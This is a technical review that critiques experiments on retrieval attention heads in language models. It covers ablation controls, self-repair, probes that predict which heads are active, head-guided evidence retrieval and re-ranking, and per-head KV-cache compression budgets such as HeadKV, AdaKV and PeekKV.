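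Random heads are a weak control if they come from different layers than the heads being tested. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, measured how much this matters in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images. On a test that hides an image in a long document, the intact model was right 55.0% of the time. Its accuracy was 35.7% with 58 random heads masked, 22.8% with 58 random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads masked, and 0% with the 58 retrieval heads masked. Masking other heads in those layers therefore caused more than half of the drop seen when the retrieval heads were masked.

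The layers that the masked heads come from don't always matter much. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) also compares masking a fixed set with masking random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer. A Qwen model that had to fetch the k-th record from its prompt was right 10.9% of the time with the 128 selected heads masked and 98.1% of the time with random ones masked.

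The damage also depends on how researchers choose the fixed set. Gema and colleagues masked 50 heads of Qwen3-8B on needle tests whose answers share no words with the needle. Masking heads chosen for copying on ordinary needle tests lowered answer quality from 0.401 to 0.292, while masking heads chosen for what their outputs contribute to the answer lowered it to 0.000. If removing a fixed set does little damage, the heads may therefore have been poorly chosen, and removing a different fixed set might do more.

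### Masking the active heads at each step

Lin and colleagues used their random identifiers as needles again and followed this procedure for every token of the answer:

1. They ran the step normally and discarded the token it produced.
2. They found the heads that had copied that token from the needle.
3. They masked these heads, ran the step again, and kept the token from the second run.

Suppose the identifier begins "3fa9" and the model has written "3f". If the first run produces "a9", the researchers mask the heads that attended most to "a9" in the prompt. The second run might then produce "b2", and the next step would continue from the incorrect "3fb2".

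One comparison condition masked the top static heads, and another masked random heads. Both masked as many heads as the per-step procedure did on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads are active at a normal step, so the static condition probably masked about 13.

The texts were 5,000 to 50,000 tokens long, and the needle's position ranged from the beginning to the end. Each combination of length and position had five runs. Llama-3.1-8B failed in almost every combination when its per-step heads were masked, but only in some when static or random heads were masked. The difference is clearly large, but it is hard to quantify because Lin and colleagues show the results as coloured grids without overall averages.

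This shows at least that removing about 13 heads chosen for the current step does more damage than removing 13 chosen once from averages. The weak effect of removing the static heads isn't surprising, since Wu and colleagues had to mask about 50 heads to bring every model's score below 50%.

### The same test on HotpotQA

On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues chose which heads to mask by attention share, the fraction of a head's attention that goes to the supporting facts after excluding the first and most recent tokens. They don't give the threshold above which a head counted as active. Masking the active heads at each step again did more damage than masking the same number of static or random heads.

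This is better evidence than the needle test. The score used to pick heads doesn't depend on the token the model is about to produce, so the researchers weren't choosing heads by how well they matched the output. They also measured F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers.

However, a head can score high with very little attention on the supporting facts. A head with 99.6% of its attention on the excluded tokens, 0.3% on the facts and 0.1% on the rest scores 0.75. A head with 30% on the facts and 30% on the rest scores only 0.5, although its attention to the facts is a hundred times greater. The procedure may therefore mask some nearly idle heads and spare more important ones. That would make the per-step condition less damaging, so it can't explain why this condition did the most damage.

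A bigger limitation is that the per-step condition uses the location of the evidence in each prompt. Masking whichever heads are attending to the supporting facts is close to hiding those facts from the model. The static heads are chosen from averages, so the selection doesn't adjust to where the evidence is in each prompt. The experiment shows that current attention identifies the heads that carry the evidence better than an average does, but it doesn't rule out that other heads could carry it.

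Lin and colleagues also have less evidence from HotpotQA than they suggest. In the conference version, they illustrate the changing heads with a plot whose axis is labelled with the sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. That sentence is a needle from the older test, so the plot presumably doesn't show a HotpotQA answer.

### Equal numbers of heads, unequal damage

The needle experiment compares equal numbers of masked heads, but many of the static heads are idle at any given step. The published averages for Llama-3.1-8B allow a rough estimate of how many active heads each condition removes. Lin and colleagues tested the conditions in the first three rows of the table, and the last three rows are possible controls.

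| Heads masked at each step | Number masked | Active heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| The step's own active heads | 13 | 13 |
| Top 13 static heads | 13 | 5.6 to 8.6 |
| Random heads | 13 | 0.2 |
| The previous step's active heads | 13 | 5.7 |
| Top 50 static heads | 50 | 11.0 |
| Top 100 static heads | 100 | 12.4 |

The range for the static heads follows from the top 20, which contain about 8.6 active heads per step. The top 13 can't contain more than that, and they should contain at least a proportional share, which is 5.6. The static condition therefore leaves between a third and just over half of the active heads working, while the per-step condition leaves none. The length of the static list contributes to that difference as much as timing does.

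Matching the average number of masked heads also doesn't match the number at each step. The number of active heads varies across steps, with a standard deviation of 7.7. At a step with 25 active heads, the per-step condition masks all 25, while the static condition still masks about 13. Lin and colleagues also report that under heavy masking, later steps often have no active heads. If they included those steps in the average, the static condition masked fewer than 13 heads at every step, including the early ones, where the first error usually decides the result.

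The scoring then magnifies the difference. An answer counts as correct only if it contains the whole identifier, and one wrong character makes the score 0. Suppose that the identifier takes 24 tokens and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. A 95% chance per token gives

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

If the model's accuracy per token were 99%, it would get 79% of the identifiers right, but at 90% it would get only 8% right. So a difference of nine percentage points in accuracy per token could produce a grid that is mostly successes in one condition and mostly failures in the other. Lin and colleagues also report ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit, but accuracy per token would be easier to interpret.

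Another problem is that the procedure selects heads using the token that the model is about to produce. The identifier is random, so information about its next token has to reach the output through heads that read the needle. Masking every head that attends most to that token blocks most of this information, whichever heads they are. The model would probably fail even if the same heads copied every token, so the failure alone is not evidence that different tokens need different heads. Only the comparison with static heads can help test that.

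Gema and colleagues faced a similar objection because they select heads that write towards the right answer, and removing such heads might lower the answer's score whether or not they retrieve anything. To test this, they masked 50 heads that contributed heavily to the answer's score, but mostly from text outside the needle. Answer quality stayed near normal, so a large contribution alone didn't explain their result. Lin and colleagues could run the same control at each step by masking heads that promote the current token without reading it from the needle.

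The comparison may also be unfair because the per-step condition masks many more heads in total. In the normal runs, 238 of Llama-3.1-8B's heads were active at least once, so the model could lose well over a hundred different heads over a long output, compared with about 13 in the static condition. This matters more if the second run masks the heads over the entire text than if it masks them only for the current token, in which case the model still has nearly all its heads at any one time. Lin and colleagues don't say which they did. In their image tests, Li and colleagues found that masking during both prefill and decoding did much more damage than masking during decoding alone.

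### Controls that would separate timing from targeting

The per-step condition differs from the static one mainly in timing and targeting. It changes the set of removed heads at the right moments, and it picks heads that are reading the needed token. Three further controls would help separate the effects of the two.

The first control would mask the heads that were active at the previous step. This keeps the number of masked heads and the rate at which the set changes, but each set is applied one token late. It would remove about 5.7 of the currently active heads, roughly as many as the low estimate for the static condition. If the late sets and the static set did similar damage, the number of active heads removed could explain both results, with no added effect from changing the set at every step. If the late sets did nearly as much damage as the current ones, the exact timing would matter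 little. Masking the set from a random earlier step would be a stricter control, because neighbouring steps share so many heads.

In a second control, while the model copies one identifier, researchers would mask the heads that were active at the same position when it copied a different one. These heads would match the position in the answer but not the token. If masking them impaired copying as much as masking the input's own heads, researchers could decide in advance which heads to mask at each position, without examining each new input.

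The third control would be a larger static set. The top 50 should contain about 11 of the 13 active heads, so masking them might do nearly as much damage as masking the per-step heads. However, masking a large enough set damages more than copying. In a pilot study on the same model, Ma and Okazaki found that performance began to drop noticeably with 30 to 50 retrieval heads masked and collapsed beyond 60. Li and colleagues found that masking the top 10% of heads made 28% of outputs repetitive, compared with 6% for the top 5%. A fair test would have to check that the model could still write normal text and do unrelated tasks. The per-step method has an advantage here because it stops copying with few heads masked at a time.

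No published study seems to have run any of these controls alongside per-step masking. The fixed-set studies used larger sets but had no per-step condition for comparison.

In the closest experiment to borrowing heads from other inputs, Li and colleagues also selected one list of 58 heads on documents of about 8,000 tokens and another on documents of 128,000 tokens. Across six models, such pairs of lists shared about 60% of their heads for images and 71% for text. With the short-document list masked, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 0% of image questions and 9.1% of text questions on documents of 100,000 tokens or more. With the long-document list masked, it answered none of either type correctly on short documents.

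Removing the heads on either list did nearly the same damage, although the lists were partly different, so the exact choice of heads can't matter much when the set is this large. But the heads that both lists share may account for most of the effect. Each list was also based on averages over 120 test cases, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the 13 removed heads were chosen from one step of one other input.

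### How models compensate for missing heads

Ablation can also underestimate a head's importance, because other parts of the model may make up for its loss, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for backups to develop.

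In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model must choose the right name in a sentence about two people, such as Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, three name-mover heads copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the model's preference for the right name as the difference between the two names' logits (scores the model turns into probabilities). Removing all three heads lowered this difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to about 2.29, because eight backup heads compensated. When Gong and colleagues also removed the backups, the total damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects.

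Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a way to measure this for a single head. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through later parts of the model. Then

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

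Replacing heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text revealed self-repair in several model families, mostly for heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the model overcompensated, giving the correct token a higher logit with the head removed than with it in place. A head's average effect is therefore a poor guide to its effect at a particular decoding step.

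Some of this compensation is automatic. The model rescales the residual stream before using it, and removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies the rest. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects to this rescaling. The effect also depends on the kind of ablation. Setting outputs to zero can distort the scale more than replacing them with typical values.

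Other compensation comes from parts of the model that normally counteract the removed head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that suppress names the model is about to predict. Removing the name-mover heads weakens that prediction, so these two heads suppress it less.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is how self-repair works in general. They vary the strength λ of a signal, where 1 is its normal value, 0 means that it is gone and −1 means that it is reversed. In this range, the contribution of a later component is close to a straight line:

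contribution = own + γλ

Suppose a component has own = 0.5 and γ = −2. It normally lowers the right answer's score by 1.5, but raises it by 0.5 when the signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it looks like a backup that has switched on.

On a true-or-false task, 68 of the 81 neurons and similar small units tested in four modern models responded reliably to the signal, though some of these reinforced it instead of opposing it. The evidence for attention heads comes from GPT-2 small, where seven of ten heads responded, all by opposing the signal. These results support opposition as an important cause of self-repair, but do not yet show that it is the only one, especially for heads that copy text from a long prompt.

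### Compensation in the per-step experiment

Lin and colleagues tested directly whether static heads compensate for masked per-step heads. On texts of 5,000 tokens, they masked k of the active heads at each step, increasing k by five at a time, with 20 runs for each value. They counted how many heads from the static top 20 became active only after the masking. For k of 5 or more, this number was between 4.5 and 7. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by k = 20. They concluded that static heads become active in response to the masking but can't replace the per-step heads.

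However, most of the masked heads were probably static heads themselves, because about 8.6 of the 13 heads active at a normal step belong to the static top 20. Masking all the active heads removes many of the strongest static heads, so the experiment tests whether the remaining static heads can replace the full active set.

The result at k = 20 is also weaker evidence about gradual loss than it appears from the curve. Only 13 heads are active at an average step, and if the counts followed a normal distribution, fewer than a fifth of steps would have more than 20. Setting k = 20 therefore masks every active head at most steps, as in the main experiment. Lin and colleagues don't say whether they also masked idle heads when fewer than k heads were active.

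The count of newly active heads is the highest at any step in each run, chosen because many later steps had no active heads and would have lowered an average. But a maximum over many steps can be much higher than the usual value. If an average of two static heads became active per step, with random (Poisson) variation, the highest count in 24 steps would average about five.

Some heads may also count as newly active even though their attention hasn't changed. Suppose a head attends most to "b2" in the needle while the model correctly writes "a9", so the head counts as inactive. If masking other heads makes the model write "b2" instead, the same head now counts as active, though it may have contributed to the error rather than compensated for the masked heads. Counting only heads that attend to the correct token would avoid this misclassification.

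Self-repair probably widens the gap between the static and per-step conditions. After 13 static heads are masked, several active heads can still copy the token and others can join them, whereas masking all the active heads leaves only those that start copying in the second run. If several heads normally copy the same token, masking the first few may have little effect and masking the last few a large one, as with the name-mover heads and their backups. The static heads could therefore matter a lot but appear unimportant when only they are masked. However, the model failed in the per-step condition even though that condition also allowed some self-repair, which is good evidence that it needs the active heads as a group.

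The heads that compensate may also differ between the two conditions. Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring how much more a head's removal matters once the original heads are gone. In the name task, this measure ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for damage and depth, the known backups ranked above other heads only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Two sets of the same size, or even with the same effect on the output, can therefore have different backups.

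They also tested whether the backups compensate. After removing the name-mover heads, they held the backups' outputs at their normal values, so the backups couldn't respond to the removal. The model's preference for the right name dropped sharply. Lin and colleagues could do the same with the newly active static heads, at a value of k where the model still copies some identifiers correctly. A further drop in accuracy would show that those heads had been compensating, and by how much.

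## Predicting the active heads and using them to find evidence

To use a step's active heads, a system has to predict them before the step ends. Lin and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state predicts which heads will be active, then used the predicted heads to choose which parts of a text the model could read. The predictions were fairly accurate, but they came from a state the model computes only after the heads have run. Choosing text this way clearly helped in only one of five models.

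### Correlating the hidden state with later activity

The final hidden state is the vector that the last layer produces at each step, and the model uses it to choose the next token. Lin and colleagues compared this vector at step n with the retrieval scores of all the heads at step n + k, for values of k from 0 to 10. They used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and a weighted sum of the heads' scores that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

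ρ = max over u and v of corr(u · xₙ, v · rₙ₊ₖ)

Here x is the hidden state, r is the list of scores, and u and v are the weights. The method then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. On the needle test, the leading correlation was 0.966 at the same step, 0.931 one step ahead and 0.915 two steps ahead. The pattern was similar on HotpotQA. The researchers conclude that the model has an internal planning mechanism for retrieval.

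The leading correlation concerns a single pattern across all the heads, which might only separate steps with many active heads from steps with few. It therefore doesn't show that a hidden state predicts which heads are active, since the hidden state could predict their number almost perfectly without containing any information about which ones they are.

The correlation one or two steps ahead can also be high without planning. If a pattern of head activity changes slowly, anything that correlates with it now will also correlate with it a step later. For example, if the pattern has a correlation of 0.964 between neighbouring steps, a correlation of 0.966 would fall only to 0.931 one step later. Position in the answer could also produce a high correlation, because every identifier has its hyphens in the same places. A hidden state that encodes how much of the identifier the model has written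 therefore predicts when the next hyphen comes, and so predicts the activity of any heads that behave differently at hyphens.

The final hidden state is also an odd place to look for a plan, because heads at later steps use keys and values computed from the outputs of earlier layers. The last layer's output can influence those heads only through the token it selects. The same information might exist in lower layers, where later heads could use it, but showing this would require altering it there, keeping the output token the same, and checking whether different heads become active at the next step.

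Some of the correlation could even be an artefact of the method, which searches for the best possible weights and can find strong correlations in unrelated data. If n steps give p independent measurements of one kind and q of another, the leading correlation between pure noise is roughly

√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)), where a = p/n and b = q/n

With 200 and 100 measurements, this is 0.71 for 1,000 steps and 0.24 for 10,000. Lin and colleagues first reduced both kinds of data to their main directions of variation, which helps, but they don't report the number of steps or a comparison with shuffled data. The correlations are probably too high to be mostly noise, though a shuffled baseline would have settled this easily.

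### Predicting individual heads

The other test is more informative because it predicts every head separately. Lin and colleagues trained a probe, a neural network much smaller than the language model, that takes the final hidden state as input and outputs a score for each head. They trained it on 70% of their data, tuned it on 20%, and tested it on the remaining 10%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the layer sizes they give imply that the probe has about 88 million parameters, around 1% of the model's total.

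On the needle test, where each head is either active or not, they measured precision (the share of predicted heads that were active) and recall (the share of active heads that the probe predicted). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On HotpotQA, the probe predicted each head's attention share for the supporting facts, and the measure was R² (the share of variance explained).

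| Model | Probe F1, needle test | Estimated F1 of static top 20 | Probe R², HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The static column gives the F1 score for naming the same 20 heads at every step, converted from the published Jaccard indexes (F1 = 2J/(1 + J)). Qwen3-8B gives the fairest comparison, because about 20 of its heads are active at an average step. For that model, the probe scores 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the static list and roughly 0.54 for repeating the previous step's heads. So the hidden state contains information about which heads are active at a particular step, not only about which heads are often active.

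The R² values are harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues don't say whether they calculated R² over all heads together or separately for each head and then averaged. Some heads attend to the supporting facts much more than others on average, so a predictor that always gave each head its own average could score well under the first method without using any information about the current step. It would score about zero under the second. The paper doesn't report a score for this predictor.

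They trained the probe only for k = 0, so it takes the hidden state from the same step as the heads it predicts, after every head has run. The probe therefore isn't useful in practice on the needle test, since a system could inspect the attention weights directly at that point. It is useful on HotpotQA, because calculating the attention share requires the locations of the supporting facts, which are what a search system has to find. A probe trained on labelled questions can estimate which heads are attending to the facts in a new question without being given those locations.

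### Letting five heads choose the visible text

To test this use, Lin and colleagues adapted a system by Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, that searches Wikipedia while a model is answering. The system decides when to search by giving each token in a draft a score:

trigger score = uncertainty × largest attention from any later token × s

Uncertainty is the entropy of the model's probabilities for that token, and s is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for all others. If a token has an entropy of 1.5 and an s of 1, and the largest share of attention it receives from any later token is 0.4, it scores 0.6. If a score exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the draft at that token and searches for relevant passages, and the model continues with those passages in its prompt.

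The adapted version searches the prompt instead of Wikipedia. It works on HotpotQA questions as follows:

1. It hides the documents, and the model drafts text from the question and its answer so far.
2. If the trigger finds a doubtful token, the system removes the text back to that sentence.
3. It makes all the documents visible for one pass and selects five heads.
4. It averages the five heads' attention, finds the positions with the highest averages, and marks a window of text around each cluster of them.
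5. It hides everything in the documents outside these windows, and the model writes the passage again.

In the per-step condition, the probe picks the five heads in step 3, while the static condition always uses the same five. Other conditions use random heads or never show the documents. Despite its name, the per-step condition picks new heads only when the trigger fires, and then keeps the chosen text for the whole rewritten passage. Su and colleagues counted between 3.0 and 3.5 searches per HotpotQA question in the original system.

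The table gives exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, followed by F1 for partial matches between answers.

| Model | Per-step heads | Static heads | New random heads each time | Documents never shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.456 / 0.559 | 0.398 / 0.510 | 0.272 / 0.367 | 0.252 / 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.384 / 0.499 | 0.428 / 0.539 | 0.224 / 0.314 | 0.184 / 0.244 |
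| Qwen3-8B | 0.286 / 0.358 | 0.278 / 0.343 | 0.210 / 0.280 | 0.220 / 0.296 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.284 / 0.384 | 0.278 / 0.379 | 0.276 / 0.376 | 0.192 / 0.275 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.202 / 0.269 | 0.186 / 0.251 | 0.082 / 0.109 | 0.172 / 0.233 |

Per-step heads did better than static heads in four models and worse in Llama-3.2-3B. On average, they scored 0.9 percentage points higher on exact match and about 0.01 higher on F1. In Llama-2-13B, random heads did almost as well as the selected ones, so the results from that model provide little evidence about either method.

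Every exact-match score is a multiple of 0.002, which suggests a test of 500 questions. The advantage is then 29 questions in Llama-3.1-8B and 8, 4 and 3 in Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-13B, while Llama-3.2-3B got 22 more questions right with static heads. If both methods answered the same n questions, the standard error of the difference δ is

√((d − δ²) / n)

where d is the share of questions that exactly one of the methods got right. If d is a fifth, the 95% margin is about 4 percentage points either way, and if d is a third it is about 5. The gain of 5.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B is therefore probably not just luck in the choice of questions. The loss of 4.4 points in Llama-3.2-3B is borderline, and the other three differences are far too small to count as evidence.

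Lin and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.2-3B is an exception because it has the fewest layers and heads, so each head may have to serve several functions. But Phi-4-mini has only 14% more heads (768 against 672), and its result was slightly in the opposite direction. Poor predictions don't seem to be the reason either, since the probe for Llama-3.2-3B had the second-highest R².

The static list for Llama-3.1-8B may have been a poor one. With static heads, the 3B model got 42.8% of answers exactly right and the 8B model only 39.8%, although the 8B model answered more questions correctly without any documents. The paper also doesn't say how the five static heads were chosen for this trial. If they were chosen for copying in needle-in-a-haystack tests, the per-step condition had an additional advantage, because its probe was trained on labelled HotpotQA questions. A fairer static list would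 contain the five heads with the highest average attention share on those questions.

### Why ten heads did so much worse than five

Lin and colleagues varied the number of heads only in Llama-3.1-8B, where the large advantage disappeared as soon as they used more than five.

| Heads used | Per-step | Static | New random heads each time | Same random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.456 | 0.398 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
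| 10 | 0.286 | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0.276 |
| 20 | 0.292 | 0.282 | 0.274 | 0.276 |

With ten heads, the per-step method's exact match was 0.286, only three questions ahead of both the static list and ten random heads. The paper describes the method as consistently superior because it has the highest score in each row. But its lead at ten and twenty heads is well within the margin of error, so the trial shows an advantage for one model at one setting.

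They attribute the drop to noise. They argue that only a few heads are active at any moment, so a system that has to use ten or twenty includes heads that aren't retrieving anything. This fits poorly with their count of about 13 active heads per step in the same model. That count comes from the needle test and uses a different score, so it doesn't rule the explanation out, but it gives no reason to expect a drop at ten heads.

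Both the per-step and static scores were also slightly higher with twenty heads than with ten, although noise from extra heads should get worse as their number grows. Averaging is fairly robust to idle heads. Suppose five good heads each put 10% of their attention on a token in the right passage. Adding five heads that put none there halves the average to 5%, but the token still ranks first unless most of the new heads focus on the same other token. That could happen with a punctuation mark that attracts attention regardless of the question, and the description of the averaging step includes nothing about excluding such tokens. A sudden drop followed by a flat line might also come from some other difference between the runs.

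HotpotQA labels the supporting facts, so the researchers could narrow down the cause by reporting how often the visible windows contained those facts for each number of heads. If the windows still contained them at ten heads, the problem would be how the model used the text; otherwise, it would be the heads or the averaging. Trying one to four heads would also help, since there is no evidence that five is the best number.

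The trial has no baseline in which the model reads all the documents. Step 3 already processes them in full, so the method doesn't save that computation, and without the baseline it is unclear whether hiding most of the text improves the answers. Lin and colleagues present the trial as a way to compare heads and acknowledge that the masking only simulates retrieval. The missing baseline matters less for comparing heads, but it limits what someone building a search system could learn from the result.

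### Choosing heads for each question

Other researchers have tried choosing heads once per question, mostly to re-rank documents. This is easier because the system needs the heads only once and the model doesn't have to generate anything. No other published trial seems to choose new heads to locate evidence while the model is answering.

Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, trained a router, a small network that selects heads based on a question's representation. They kept the 64 heads that ranked documents best on their own. For each training question, they then searched for the best combination of up to eight of these heads, adding one at a time while the ranking improved, then trying swaps. The router learned from these combinations to predict which heads to use for new questions.

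They compared it with two fixed lists: Zhang and colleagues' QRscore heads and Tran and colleagues' contrastive heads. The scores below use the same 0-to-100 ranking measure as before and cover BEIR and BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions need more reasoning.

| Model | BEIR: router | BEIR: QRscore | BEIR: contrastive | BRIGHT: router | BRIGHT: QRscore | BRIGHT: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
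| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.0 | 42.5 | 36.9 | 17.2 | 12.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.6 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 50.0 | 47.5 | 19.8 | 18.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.9 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 16.5 | 14.8 | 15.9 |

The router always had the best average, but it beat the better fixed list by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. In seven of the eight comparisons, the two fixed lists differed by more than the router's lead. The choice of fixed list therefore usually matters more than whether the list changes with the question. The router's practical advantage is that it did well on both benchmarks, whereas the better fixed list was the QRscore heads on BEIR and the contrastive heads on BRIGHT.

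Even the small gain may not come from adapting to each question. The router was trained on combinations found by searching directly for good rankings, while both fixed lists came from measures of attention. Tian and colleagues don't include the obvious control, a single fixed list found by the same search using average ranking quality over all the training questions. The router was also often worse than the contrastive list on code and mathematics questions. They suggest that this is because its training data consisted of general web searches. This explanation is plausible, and it points to a drawback of per-input selection, since the router itself has to generalise to new kinds of question.

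A more direct comparison found no benefit from selecting heads for each question instead of keeping them fixed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, trained Qwen3-4B to rank passages using the attention of 16 fixed heads, all in layers 17 to 24. They also trained versions that selected 16 heads for each question from a given range of layers. On questions about long stories, the fixed heads put 28.9% of the relevant passages in the top three. Selecting heads per question gave 28.2% when choosing from the same layers, 28.5% from layers 28 to 35 and 24.5% from layers 10 to 17.

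The heads selected per question from layers 17 to 24 overlapped little with the fixed ones but performed almost the same. This is probably because training can teach many different heads to find relevant passages. Before training, the choice of heads mattered more. On HotpotQA, the 16 fixed heads put 90.2% of the relevant passages in the top three, compared with 81.2% to 84.9% for three random sets from the same layers. The result is therefore evidence against per-question selection in models trained for ranking, but weaker evidence against it in models without that training.

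A fixed list of heads can also follow evidence that changes during an answer, because the heads can shift their attention. *DySCO*, which adjusts attention while the model writes, uses a fixed set of QRscore heads. The ranking method *Re³Rank* (2026) also estimates relevance from heads selected once, on a small annotated set, but its score can use attention from any chosen positions in the text, not only from the question. The static condition in the trial by Lin and colleagues kept the same five heads but measured their attention again at every retrieval, so the system could show the model different passages as the answer progressed.

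## Choosing heads for cache compression once, per prompt or after one token

Cache compression is a demanding test of head selection because the system deletes cached keys and values it may need later. The KV cache grows with every token. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-8B needs a cache of 137 GB or more for a million tokens, which is too large for an 80 GB graphics card. Many compression methods therefore give each head a budget, the number of earlier tokens whose keys and values it can keep. In models like Llama-3.1-8B, where groups of four heads share keys and values, the budget is set for each group.

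A head with a small budget still runs, but it can attend only to the tokens it has kept, so the model's accuracy falls if the head needed the discarded ones. In *RazorAttention*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of heads matters by limiting most heads to the latest 4,000 tokens. On questions about long documents, the model scored 46.9 when every head kept its full cache and 40.8 when none did. Giving full caches only to selected retrieval heads raised the score to 45.5, recovering about three quarters of the loss, while giving them to random heads left it at 40.7.

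### Profiles made in advance

Tang and colleagues selected heads by giving the model 2,500 random tokens repeated four times. They chose the 14% of heads that attended most to the token following the current one in an earlier copy, and the 1% that attended most to the current token's earlier copy. Because the tokens were random, the list can't be tailored to any subject. On LongBench, a set of realistic long-document tasks, using this fixed list lowered the average score by at most 0.6 points in four models. But the other heads still kept at least 4,000 recent tokens, plus an average of the dropped tokens, so a poor choice of heads would have done less harm than with the smaller caches described below.

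DuoAttention chooses heads by their effect on the output instead of their attention. Xiao and colleagues gave each group of heads a gate α between 0 and 1 and mixed two versions of its output:

output = α × (output with all tokens) + (1 − α) × (output with only the first and latest tokens)

The training text hid ten random 32-word passkeys, which the model had to repeat. Training adjusted only the gates, keeping the model's final hidden states close to their normal values while a penalty pushed the gates towards 0. Groups whose gates stayed high then kept their full cache on every input. To match normal accuracy on the needle test, a model without shared keys and values needed full caches for 25% of its heads, and a model with shared keys and values needed them for 50%.

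Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Heads Matter*, introduced HeadKV, which gives heads cache budgets of different sizes. It scores heads on needle-in-a-haystack tests that require some reasoning. In one, the model has to work out whether John or Mary is younger before it can find that person's favourite thing. HeadKV scores each head by its total attention to the right answer, because the original retrieval score gives many heads a zero and so can't rank them.

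With 128 tokens per head in Llama-3-8B, budgets based on the reasoning needles averaged 32.0 on six question-answering datasets, compared with 30.4 for budgets based on the original retrieval score and 32.9 for the full cache. Both profiles were static, so the gain came from the choice of calibration test, not from adapting to the input.

### Attention at the end of the prompt

*Ada-KV* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) sets each head's cache budget anew for every prompt. It averages each head's attention over the last tokens of the prompt, typically 32. If a layer can keep B entries in total, the method finds the B largest averaged weights across all the layer's heads, and each head's budget is the number of those weights that belong to it.

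They justify this with an upper limit on how much the deletions can change the layer's output:

change ≤ 2hC − 2C × (total attention weight on the kept tokens)

Here h is the number of heads and C is a constant for the layer. Keeping the B largest weights minimizes this limit. However, the limit is guaranteed only for the queries used to measure the attention, so the method also relies on the same tokens staying important.

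In Fu and colleagues' comparison, HeadKV, which makes a static choice, scored 32.0, and AdaKV, which chooses per input, scored 28.5. The gap may not come from the static choice, because HeadKV had two other advantages. It could move memory between layers, while AdaKV only divides a fixed amount within each layer. Fu and colleagues also tried eight values for the share of memory that HeadKV redistributes and reported the best result.

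### Attention at the first content token

Go and Park found that the first content token (the first that isn't just formatting) identifies the important heads better than the end of the prompt does. Their method, PeekKV, therefore generates text up to that token with the full cache, scores the heads there, and then compresses the prompt's cache.

A head's score is again its largest attention weight on any single prompt position, and a group's score S is the sum of its heads' scores. With G groups in the model, group g gets the budget

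budget = min(r + P × S_g / ΣS, c), where P = G × (b − r)

The average budget is b, the minimum is r, and the ceiling c is about the length of the prompt. Suppose four groups have scores of 1.2, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.05, with b = 100, r = 8 and c = 200. Then P is 4 × 92 = 368.

| Group | Share of total score | Budget before the ceiling | Final budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 8 + 220.8 = 228.8 | 200 |
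| 2 | 30% | 8 + 110.4 = 118.4 | 118.4 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 8 + 27.6 = 35.6 | 35.6 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 8 + 9.2 = 17.2 | 17.2 |

Group 1 can keep the entire prompt, while group 4 keeps less than a tenth of it. PeekKV doesn't give the other groups the 28.8 tokens of budget that group 1 can't use, so the average falls to 92.8 tokens per group. On real prompts, the top 10% of groups took 44% of the memory.

HeadKV uses the same formula except for the ceiling (its minimum is b − b/β, where β is the setting that Fu and colleagues tuned). The two methods therefore differ mainly in where the scores come from and which tokens each head keeps.

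To choose tokens, PeekKV estimates how much a head's output would change without each one. If a token has attention weight a and value v, deleting it scales up the other weights by 1/(1 − a), so the head's weighted sum o changes by exactly

a / (1 − a) × (o − v)

PeekKV multiplies this by the head's output matrix, takes the length of the result, and adds up these lengths across the heads in a group. It then keeps the tokens with the highest totals for that group.

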